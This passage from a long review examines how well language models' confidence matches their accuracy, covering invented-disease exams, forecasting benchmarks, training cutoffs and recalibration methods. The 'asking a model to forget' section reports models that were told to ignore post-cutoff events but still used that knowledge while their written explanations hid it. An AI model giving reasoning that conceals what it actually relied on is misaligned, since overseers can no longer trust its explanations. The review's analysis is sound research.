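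Griot and colleagues measured part of this effect by showing DeepSeek-V3 only the options, without the questions. It chose the keyed answer 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it saw the questions. The options alone account for nearly half of its lead over chance. The options it chose did not differ significantly in length from the others, so it wasn't simply picking the longest one.

The model's written reasoning suggests that it also used other cues. DeepSeek-V3 applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, made up facts about an invented scan, and favored more specific options, reasoning that exam writers tend to make the right answer specific. In one reply it called the disease fictional and then answered anyway, which is reasonable when the prompt offers no way to decline. But reasoning step by step raised its score by only 0.2 percentage points, so the written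 reasons may not have determined its choices.

Only two physicians took the test, and they reported that the invented terms led them to guess, so their low scores don't show that people can't detect the cues.

Models that did better on real medical exams also tended to score higher on the Glianorex questions. Accuracy on US medical licensing questions explained about 60% of the variation in English Glianorex scores. Griot and colleagues see this as a sign that medical benchmarks partly measure pattern recognition. The correlation could also arise because careful reading of case descriptions, a useful skill even if it is not medical knowledge, improves scores on both tests.

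Griot and colleagues also tested two versions of Mistral 7B with further medical training, Meerkat, which had been trained only on multiple-choice questions, and Internist.ai, which they had developed themselves. Both did better than Mistral 7B in English, and the researchers write that neither did in French. Their figures support this only for Meerkat. Internist.ai scored 61% and 59% on the two sets of French questions, against 56% and 50% for Mistral 7B. The evidence that medical training mainly teaches exam technique is therefore weaker than the researchers suggest.

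The study selected each model's answer by comparing the likelihoods of the options but did not report the likelihoods themselves, so its results do not show how confident the models were.

### Models that agree on made-up facts

Language models can also predict the answers to questions that other models invent. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) told one model to make up a concept, write a hard four-option question about it as if it were real, and mark one option as correct. Another model then answered the question. One example asks which celestial event heralds the return of the "Enlightened Sage Paulasha" in the texts of the "Zorban faith".

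The researchers used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families and 8,840 questions on 17 academic subjects. When a model wrote the question directly, the answering models agreed with its answer key 54% of the time. When the model first wrote a paragraph explaining the concept and based the question on that paragraph, agreement rose to 86%, although the answering models never saw the paragraph.

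These rates leave out refusals. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the direct questions but 87% of those based on a paragraph. Most other models rarely refused the questions based on a paragraph.

Zhou and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the agreement.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The keyed option is the longest | Rank the options by length | For most authors, true of over half of the paragraph-based questions, but length barely helped on direct ones |
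| The keyed option has the most predictable wording | Score each option as a reply to the question, without showing the others | Picked the keyed option on 32% to 34% of direct questions and about half of paragraph-based ones |
| Authors favor certain positions for the keyed option | Compare the original order with a shuffled one | Agreement was high even after shuffling; the original order mostly raised it, by up to 10 points when a model answered its own direct questions |
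| Chat training makes the models alike | Test Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B before chat training | They did about as well as the chat versions |
| Any language model can do it | Test older models with up to 20 billion parameters | Most were at or barely above chance |
| Text becomes more predictable as a model writes more | Have a model write five questions in a row | Later questions were easier, as were longer ones |

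Length and predictable wording help, but neither is enough to explain the results. Three of the researchers also tried to guess the answers to 340 questions, using any clues they could find. They did much worse than the models, though both did better on the paragraph-based questions. So people can pick up some of the cues, but fewer than the models do.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models share an "imagination" because they learned from similar text. The agreement on direct questions supports this, since it tended to be highest when the model answering a question had also written it or came from the same family as the model that did. But the training data of many of these models are secret, so the researchers could not test the explanation directly. The older models' poor results support it only weakly, because those models may have been bad at answering any question with a letter.

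Ordinary inference probably explains much of the 86%. One paragraph-based question is about which factor does *not* help a story resonate with readers subconsciously, according to the invented theory of Narrative Resonance. The options are universal human experiences, archetypal themes, symbolic motifs and adherence to literary conventions. A reader can pick out the last as the odd one without knowing the theory.

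In a second experiment, the models wrote questions about made-up stories, and the results fit this explanation. Agreement was again 54% on direct questions, but it rose only to 58% when the models wrote the story first. Questions based on a paragraph about a scientific concept tend to have answers that follow from the concept's name and description, while details in a story, such as what someone found in an old locket, are more arbitrary.

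The Glianorex questions were also based on a text, and again a model had no clear advantage on questions it had written. GPT-4 Turbo answered 65% of its own English questions correctly and 69% of Claude's. Cues that any capable model can use explain this better than a habit specific to one model.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure calibration. A confidence of 0.86 on every paragraph-based question would have matched the average agreement with the hidden keys, but it would not help someone find out whether a claim is true.

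To check whether the models could tell that the concepts were invented, the researchers also added a fifth option stating that the question can't be answered because the concept doesn't exist. For paragraph-based questions, the models chose this option much less often, on average, than they recognized the paragraph as fictional when asked directly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the paragraph contains more clues than the question alone, but it suggests that a model can choose a substantive answer even when it could identify the subject as fictional.

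### Jev and GPT-6 Sol on a fictional organ

The researchers who invented the fictional organ Glianorex also built MetaMedQA, a set of medical exam questions, some of which have no correct medical answer. Each question has four medical options, followed by "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". For the 100 questions about the Glianorex, the only correct choice is "I don't know or cannot answer".

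This reverses the scoring used in the Glianorex study, where a model gets a point for correctly working out which treatment the author had in mind. The same answer gets no point on MetaMedQA. Choosing a medical option on MetaMedQA can therefore reflect good use of cues as well as a failure to notice that the organ doesn't exist.

In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave all 1,373 questions to Jev 1.13 and GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. They ran GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning and with none. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the key.

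| Correct answer | Questions | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical option | 1,096 | 86.5 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| "None of the above" | 115 | 53.9 | 73.9 | 69.6 |
| "I don't know" | 162 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| All questions | 1,373 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 80.7 |

GPT-6 Sol was clearly better than Jev at finding the right medical answer and at detecting when that answer was missing. With medium reasoning, it was no better than Jev at choosing "I don't know", and the 1.9-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. Jev chose "I don't know" only 18 times in the test, but 17 of those choices were right.

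On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, the models chose as follows:

| Choice | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical option | 52 | 63 | 40 |
| "None of the above" | 38 | 28 | 56 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The answer key marks "none of the above" as wrong, which is harsh because one can reasonably hold that no listed statement about a nonexistent organ is true. If both ways of rejecting the medical options counted as right, Jev's score would rise from 10% to 48%. GPT-6 Sol's would rise from 9% to 37% with reasoning and from 4% to 60% without it, moving GPT-6 Sol without reasoning from last place to first.

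Both models reacted to the fictional organ, though they rarely answered "I don't know". Jev rejected all four medical options 48% of the time when asked about the organ, compared with 3.0% when one of the options was right. It did so on only 10 of the 62 other questions whose correct answer was "I don't know". Unfamiliar terms may be easier to notice than the flaws in some of those questions, such as a reference to a missing image.

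With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol chose a medical option for the organ 63 times, compared with 40 without it. On the other 62 questions, the number rose only from 52 to 55. The model may have used the reasoning to work out which answer best fit the case description. A reader can do the same with the case of the man who works night shifts. The study did not test this explanation, and it ran each model only once.

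Neither model received a warning that some questions might be unanswerable, so both had some reason to answer each medical exam question as if it had a medical answer. In an earlier MetaMedQA study that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the questions where that was the correct answer. Prompts that warned about unanswerable questions raised the rate to between 44.4% and 51.8%. A warning might help Jev and GPT-6 Sol too, but GPT-4o is an older model, so its results don't show how large the effect would be.

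Option order could also have affected the choices, because "None of the above" and "I don't know" were always the last two options, and earlier tests found that position can strongly influence some models. The questions were also public before either model's release, so a model could have learned from its training data that the organ is fictional, or even learned the answer key.

### How confident the models were

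Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report probabilities for MetaMedQA as a whole. GPT-6 Sol had to state a probability for each option, while Jev returned its own option probabilities.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the chosen option | 0.811 | 0.973 |
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| ECE | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.845 | 0.801 |
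| Answers with a probability of at least 0.9 | 52.9% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 93.4% | 85.9% |

Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, but it could not answer more questions at a given accuracy. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, both were right about 94% of the time. GPT-6 Sol matched Jev despite its less useful probabilities because it was more accurate overall.

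There is no separate figure for the fictional organ, but the totals give minimum counts. Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 to only 48 of its 346 wrong answers, so at least 42 of its 90 wrong answers about the organ had probabilities below 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would have withheld those answers. GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning gave less than 0.9 to only 57 of its wrong answers, so at least 34 of its 91 wrong answers about the organ had probabilities of 0.9 or more.

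In the whole test, Jev wrongly chose "none of the above" or "I don't know" only once with a probability of at least 0.8. At least 37 of its 38 "none of the above" answers about the organ therefore had a probability below 0.8, so Jev was usually unsure when it rejected the medical options. Its 52 choices of a medical option, however, could have had almost any mix of probabilities.

The unanswerable questions could account for the whole gap between Jev's average confidence and its accuracy. Jev's probabilities add up to about 1,114 expected right answers, 87 more than the 1,027 it got. Of the 162 questions whose key was "I don't know", it got 17 right. If its mean probability on those questions was 0.64, they would account for the whole excess, and its average confidence on the other 1,211 questions would equal its accuracy. This is only a possibility, but 0.64 is plausible given Jev's confidence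 on lists with no correct option.

The same explanation can't account for GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence. Even if the model had given a probability of 1 to its answers on all 162 questions, its average confidence on the remaining questions would still have exceeded its accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) gives results for two other models on the same 1,373 questions. Each model returned an answer, a stated confidence and a judgment of whether it needed more information. GPT-5.5 got 84.9% right with a mean confidence of 91.2% and an ECE of 0.062. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano got 56.4% right with a mean confidence of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.276. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well for GPT-5.5 (AUROC 0.819) and barely for GPT-4.1-nano (0.582). GPT-5.5's mean confidence was still high when it was wrong.

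GPT-5.5 recognized 56.2% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-4.1-nano 25.9%, compared with 8.6% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-4.1-nano is a small, older model and is unlikely to be truly three times as good at this as GPT-6 Sol. Asking whether more information is needed probably hints that the question may be unanswerable, much like the warnings given to GPT-4o. If so, these rates reflect the prompt as much as the models. If GPT-5.5's 56.2% refers to the same 162 questions, it recognized 91 of them. Only 62 of the 162 are about anything other than the fictional organ, so GPT-5.5 must have recognized at least 29 of the organ questions.

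*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) measured stated confidence in four families of open models (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). Confidence was moderate on correct answers to factual questions and high on fabricated answers. The AUROC for using stated confidence to separate correct answers from fabrications was between 0.28 and 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance. At 0.28, a randomly drawn fabrication has higher stated confidence than a randomly drawn correct answer about 72% of the time. Keeping only the most confident answers would therefore increase the share of fabrications.

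This is consistent with GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.819 on MetaMedQA. The models are different, and the MetaMedQA figure measures how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers across all kinds of exam questions, most of them about real medicine. A model's confidence can separate these well overall even if the model remains confident on the few questions about an invented subject. Neither result covers option probabilities, which can differ greatly from stated confidence in the same model.

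### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could in principle give lower probabilities when a question contains a name that was rare or absent in its training data, but only if it processes unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a difference using 21 open models.

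The researchers compared two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some are about well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others use newly generated names, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The researchers gave the generated names letter patterns similar to those of the names they imitated, so that odd spelling would be less likely to explain any difference.

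In the prompting experiment, a model first judged whether real statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were true, false or neither. It then judged them again after a list of 100 made-up statements that the experiment treated as true. Dies and colleagues measured the share of real statements first called true that the model no longer called true. This share was often above 50% when the list contained newly generated names, and generally lower when it contained familiar fiction.

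The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from others using a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They retrained the classifier after relabeling one kind of made-up statement as true. Relabeling the newly generated statements generally changed its classification of real statements more than relabeling familiar fiction did, although the effect was stronger in the prompting experiment.

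So familiarity affects both the models' internal processing and their answers, but this does not show that the models are less confident in claims about unfamiliar names. Dies and colleagues measured how invented statements disturb judgments about real ones, and recorded only which of the three options had the highest probability. A statement could stop being classified as true whether the probability of "true" fell from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.41 to 0.39. A direct test of calibration would have to report the option probabilities for invented names and for matched real ones.

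## Facts after the training cutoff and evidence missing from the prompt

A question can have a correct option that can't be determined from the training data or the prompt. The fact may be too recent for the training data, such as the winner of last month's election. It may still be undecided, such as the winner of next month's election. Or it may be specific to one case and missing from the prompt, such as a customer's subscription plan when the support ticket doesn't mention it.

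A model that doesn't know an answer can still be calibrated. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 30 of 100 yes/no questions. The table compares five ways of answering them.

| Forecaster | Probability of "yes" | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the 30% rate | 0.30 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Splits evenly and picks "no" | 0.50 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Is almost sure of "no" | 0.05 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
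| Has useful clues | 0.10 on half, 0.50 on the rest | 70% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Knows the answers | 0 or 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster with clues can sort the questions into two groups of 50, one with five "yes" answers and the other with 25. This improves the Brier score but doesn't raise accuracy.

A search can take a model straight to the last row if the fact is settled, but it can only supply better clues if the event is undecided. For a missing detail about one customer, general knowledge gives at most the rate among similar customers, which the model may not know unless the prompt states it. Without search, a model faces the same problem with a recent event as with a future one, so test results depend heavily on whether the models could search.

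### Settled events, without search

KalshiBench uses events that were over by the time of the test but too recent for the models' training data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of future events. The questions cover 13 categories, mainly sports, politics and entertainment, and all resolved in October or November 2025. The answer to 40% of them was "yes", so always answering "no" would be right 60% of the time. The prompt contained the question and the rules for settling it, but no search results.

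Each of the five models wrote out some reasoning, answered yes or no, and gave a number from 0 to 100. They got 64% to 69% right. Nel reports ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

Much of that difference probably comes from GPT-5.2 reporting the wrong probability. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", so a model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote a number below 50 only once. It evidently gave its confidence in its own answer, and the ECE calculation then counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

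| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference (points) | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |

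The difference between mean confidence and accuracy is a safer measure here. Mean confidence counts a 10 as 90% confidence in "no", so it hardly depends on how a model used the number. By this measure, all five models were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was not the worst. The true ECEs may be somewhat larger than these differences, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out when confidence is averaged. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

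GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, which Nel describes as reasoning-enhanced, have the largest differences. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the three come from different developers, Nel did not test any model both with and without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked all five models to reason before answering. Nel's finding that four of the five models did worse than always predicting 40% is also doubtful, because the Brier scores behind it use the same ambiguous numbers.

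Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, avoided the ambiguity by asking for a single probability. They gave six models 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without search or added context. On the half of the questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the true share of "yes" answers would have scored 0.216, which corresponds to a split of about 32% to 68%, close to the example above.

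The Claude models therefore extracted some information from the questions, but less than the forecaster with clues in the example, whose score improved by 0.04. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. Among the older open models, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, about the same as the constant forecast, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, clearly worse. Comparing the models with the constant forecast is slightly unfair to them, since it uses a rate that nobody could have known in advance.

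The form of the question can matter more than the date of the event. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six models. The four-option questions ask which approach will solve a given problem. The yes/no questions ask whether a specific result will appear by a certain date, and in some of these the researchers changed a detail so that the correct answer is "no".

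On advances after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 without search got 79% of the four-option questions right but only 49% of the yes/no questions. On the four-option questions, its ECE was 0.033 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.022, about as good as Jev's 0.025 on MMLU. The other four models had ECEs of at least 0.2. On the yes/no questions, all six models were overconfident, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31. Since their accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%, they were probably 65% to 80% confident in their answers.

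The four-option questions probably contain more clues than yes/no questions about whether an effect will exceed an exact threshold. A description of a problem can contain hints about the approach that solved it, just as a case description contained hints about the right treatment for the invented Glianorex. The best models' low ECEs therefore show that models can be well calibrated on facts after their training cutoff when the question gives them something to reason from.

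### Undecided events, with search

Wu and colleagues also measured how search affects answers about when an advance would become public. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the exact month. For advances after the model's cutoff, search limited to older information raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.07. Unrestricted search, which could find the advance itself, raised it by another 0.44.

An answer can't leak before the event has happened. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok to forecast all 104 matches about a day before each one. All four could search the web. Each model gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw, and the outcome it rated most probable was correct 65% to 68% of the time.

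The ECE was 0.068 for Gemini, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for GPT-5.5 and 0.116 for Claude. All four were underconfident, which is the opposite of what Nel found. However, 104 matches are too few to measure calibration precisely. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.08 from chance alone. The agreement between the four models adds little evidence, because they made the same pick in 92% of the matches. Favorites also won more often than the betting odds implied, so anyone who followed the odds would have looked underconfident.

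The models largely followed the odds. Their probabilities for a win by the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and none had a better Brier score than the market. The test is therefore good evidence that models with search can produce sensible probabilities, but it doesn't show how they behave when the information is unavailable.

The same is true of forecasting tournaments. In FutureEval, which the forecasting website Metaculus runs, professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they led by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Such scores measure knowledge and calibration together.

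Research is a large part of what forecasting agents do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. It also reports that forecasting agents have probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a well-known test, but are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

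### Uncertain cutoffs

Testing a model without search requires knowing when its training data end, and researchers often disagree about that date. Wu and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5's cutoff in January 2025, while Li, Li and Cong estimate July 2025. For DeepSeek-R1, Wu and colleagues give July 2024, while Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, give January 2025. The dates differ possibly because the amount of data falls off gradually, so one date may mark where it becomes thin and another where it ends.

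Li, Li and Cong treat every question that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward as post-cutoff, but they list a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By their counts, this model answered 1,152 of these questions, and only 664 of them resolved after its cutoff. The answers to the other 42% could have been in its training data. Its Brier score was no better than those of the other Claude models, so any leak probably had little effect. Claude Opus 4.1, which has a cutoff of March 2025, doesn't have this problem and had the best score.

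KalshiBench leaves less time between training cutoff and question resolution. Nel lists October 2025 as the cutoff for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and some questions resolved that month.

Researchers can estimate a model's training cutoff by finding the date after which its answers suddenly get worse, instead of relying on the date its developer gives. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this with time-sensitive factual questions. For the small open model Gemma 3 4B, it places the drop at January 2024. The average answer score fell from 0.36 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 2, and refusals rose from 0.4% to 12.6%. The larger Gemma 3 27B had more knowledge but refused more often, declining 46.1% of the questions after its cutoff.

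The date of a question can also be a misleading guide to whether a model knows the answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) compared how well models fact-checked claims published before and after their cutoffs. GPT-4o was right about 72.6% of the earlier claims and 80.5% of the later ones. One likely reason is that a new claim can concern an old event that the model knows about. To test missing knowledge, researchers need to date the fact itself rather than the claim about it.

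### Confidence before and after the cutoff

The most direct test would compare option probabilities for similar facts from just before and just after a model's training cutoff. Several of these studies make similar comparisons, but none makes exactly this one.

Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on questions that resolved before all of their training cutoffs and 0.24 on those that resolved after. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions were not much harder in themselves.

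The change also came at a different time for each model. GPT-5.1, whose training cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204 on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose training data extend to around the end of that year, scored 0.136 on the same questions. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither model could have seen, so general ability doesn't explain its lead on the late-2024 questions.

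This is strong evidence that the models' knowledge drops off at their cutoffs, but not that their calibration gets worse. In the example with a 30% rate, a forecaster's Brier score rises from 0 to 0.21 when the forecaster knows only the rate instead of the answers, but the ECE stays at 0.

Li, Li and Cong separate the two effects for Claude Opus. They split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

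Reliability is the average squared gap between probability and frequency, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of "yes" answers. In the example, the forecaster who knows only the rate has a reliability and a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.21. The clues raise the resolution to 0.04, which gives the score of 0.17.

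| Component | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved after mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |

Opus became worse at telling which events would happen, but its calibration did not get worse and may have improved. A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points, compared with 15 for the earlier questions. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance.

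A model does not necessarily know a fact from before its training cutoff. All four Claude models had slightly better Brier scores on the later questions, unlike the models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested. Many Polymarket questions may be too obscure for a model to remember the answer even if it appeared in the training data. The most heavily traded questions, which are probably the best known, fit this explanation, because they were slightly easier for the Claude models than the least traded ones before the cutoff and slightly harder after it. Wu and colleagues' scientific questions also show little change at the cutoff. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the four-option questions was only 3.8 percentage points lower on later advances.

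In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-1.7B on short factual questions without answer options. It got 47.3% right when the fact was from before its training cutoff and 19.5% when it was from after. Token probabilities averaged about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest. This difference is too small to be useful in practice, but token probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is. Refusals, for example, had high probabilities because their phrasing is fluent and assertive.

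The model refused 147 questions, all about facts from after the cutoff. It never refused an obscure question about facts from before the cutoff, although it got two thirds of those wrong. Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, so the model seems to refuse when a question includes a recent date, not whenever it lacks the answer. Kazei also wrote many of the post-cutoff questions specifically to elicit refusals, so the refusal rate on ordinary questions about recent facts may be lower.

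### Asking a model to forget

Because new events are scarce, some researchers test forecasting on old ones and tell the model to ignore what happened later. If this worked, they could also easily compare calibration with and without knowledge of the same fact.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work reliably. Li, Wang and colleagues told their models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. This closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between questions whose answers the models could have seen and questions whose answers they could not. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, which may be because prominent events are harder to ignore.

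In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023. It explained that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified the accession, but those ratifications came after the date in the instruction. Most leaks are harder to spot. When models reasoned step by step under the instruction, an automated check found no forbidden information in more than 98% of their explanations, but their forecasts were still more accurate than they should have been without such information. When answering directly, models trained for reasoning had larger remaining gaps than the others (0.086 against 0.064).

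A low ECE on leaked answers, like a low ECE on the MMLU questions that Jev may have seen in training, is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on events it knows nothing about.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests a newer, recall-based way of prompting models to respect a cutoff. It uses factual questions that every model answers correctly without the instruction, so that missing knowledge isn't mistaken for successful forgetting. But it judges success by the model's answer, and a model could give the answer that fits the earlier date while assigning it a different probability than a model that never learned the later fact.

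### Evidence missing from the prompt

The medical warnings described earlier, which hardly changed GPT-5's stated confidence, left all the clinical facts in place. Sharma and colleagues removed a fact from their generated support tickets. Their prompt defines a ticket's priority on a scale from 0 to 4. The issue counts for 0 to 2 points, an angry customer adds one, and a gold or enterprise account adds one. For example, an angry enterprise customer's request to change an email address scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the ticket doesn't state the account type, the priority could be 2 or 3.

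On tickets like this, Jev gave a mean probability of 0.89 to the level it rated more likely. Sharma and colleagues consider the two levels equally good, so each should get about 0.5. But the right split depends on how many of these customers have gold or enterprise accounts. If 30% do, the lower level should get 0.7. A probability of 0.89 would be right only if the level Jev rated more likely were correct for about nine tickets in ten.

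Jev's answer may reflect a defensible reading of the rule, in which a customer gets the extra point only if the ticket mentions a gold or enterprise account. The prompt doesn't say what to do when the account type is missing. But if software uses the probability to decide whether to look up the account, 0.89 is misleadingly high, because the account type is still unknown. Jev's probabilities for the same question were too low on complete tickets, but they seem to be too high when the account type is missing.

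The three Kev models gave their preferred level a probability between 0.28 and 0.51. Sharma and colleagues say the models split their probability between the two possible levels. That can't be quite right for the model at 0.28, because it gave those two levels at most 0.56 in total, leaving at least 0.44 for levels that the rule excludes. The Kev models also got only 28% to 57% of the priorities right on complete tickets, so their lower probabilities may reflect trouble with the rule more than a response to the missing account type.

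Evidence can also go missing without the user noticing. The English version of Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and its options, and ignores the end of any longer text. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested how this affects its probabilities. They placed a short passage that determines the answer at different points in an 1,800-token document of otherwise irrelevant text. Whether the passage was cut off depended on its position and on how much text they let Laya read.

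They tested the released model and two versions with further training, one on short texts and the other on both short texts and long documents. The AUROC in the table measures the separation between requests with the passage visible and requests with it cut off.

| Version | Accuracy, passage visible | Accuracy, passage cut off | Confidence, visible | Confidence, cut off | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
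| Released | 38.5% | 26.4% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Trained on short texts | 40.8% | 27.2% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Trained on long documents | 68.4% | 27.2% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Without the passage, all three versions were right about as often as random guessing, which is 27.0% of the time. A guesser who knew the most common answer to each question would be right 35.6% of the time, so even its confidence should be only about 0.36.

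The released version used the passage poorly even when it was visible, so its constant confidence isn't very surprising. The version trained on long documents is a better test because it clearly used the passage. When the passage was cut off, its accuracy fell by 41 percentage points but its confidence fell by only 5, so its overconfidence grew from 19 to 55 points.

A threshold of 0.9 would have given little protection against wrong answers. This version exceeded that threshold on 59% of the requests without the passage, and 65% of those answers were wrong. With the passage visible, only 18% of the answers above the threshold were wrong.

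The AUROC also varied widely between tasks, from the overall value of 0.55. It was 0.77 on questions about hardware failures, so low confidence was some indication that the passage was missing. It was 0.24 on questions about whether a text was positive, neutral or negative, so the model was usually *more* confident without the passage. This can happen if a model has a default answer. When Khan and T removed the passage from the documents altogether, the released version gave the same answer to the sentiment question 91% of the time.

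All the documents are artificial, and a language model wrote the passages and their labels, so the exact figures may not apply to real documents. But the way the text gets cut off doesn't depend on its content. Laya's software reports when it has shortened a text, but this message doesn't affect the probabilities, and it appears even when the part the model read included the decisive passage.

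## Whether rescaling the probabilities fixes the mismatch

A post-hoc correction changes a model's reported probabilities without changing the model. The user collects answers whose correctness is known, fits a function to them and applies it to later answers. This often works well on questions similar to those used for the fit. On questions with no correct option it can increase the error, because the function is usually fitted to questions that have one.

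### How the corrections work

Temperature scaling divides each option's score by one positive number T before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{e^{s_1/T} + e^{s_2/T} + \dots + e^{s_K/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The usual method is to choose the T that minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct option. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the options within a question, so accuracy stays the same.

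Users of a hosted model such as Jev don't see its scores, but they can still apply a temperature. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) proves that raising each reported probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total has the same effect as applying temperature T to the scores. But Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and a probability rounded to 1.00 stays at 1.00 whatever the temperature.

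Platt scaling uses only the confidence c and ignores how the rest of the probability is divided. It fits two numbers, a and b, so that the corrected confidence q matches the share of right answers:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) gives an example for Laya, a small open decision model. On questions with twelve options, the fit has a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, which turns a confidence of 0.999 into 0.78.

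Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It looks for the function g that comes closest to the outcomes without ever decreasing:

$$\min_g \sum_n \left(y_n - g(c_n)\right)^2 \quad \text{with } g(c) \le g(c') \text{ whenever } c \le c'$$

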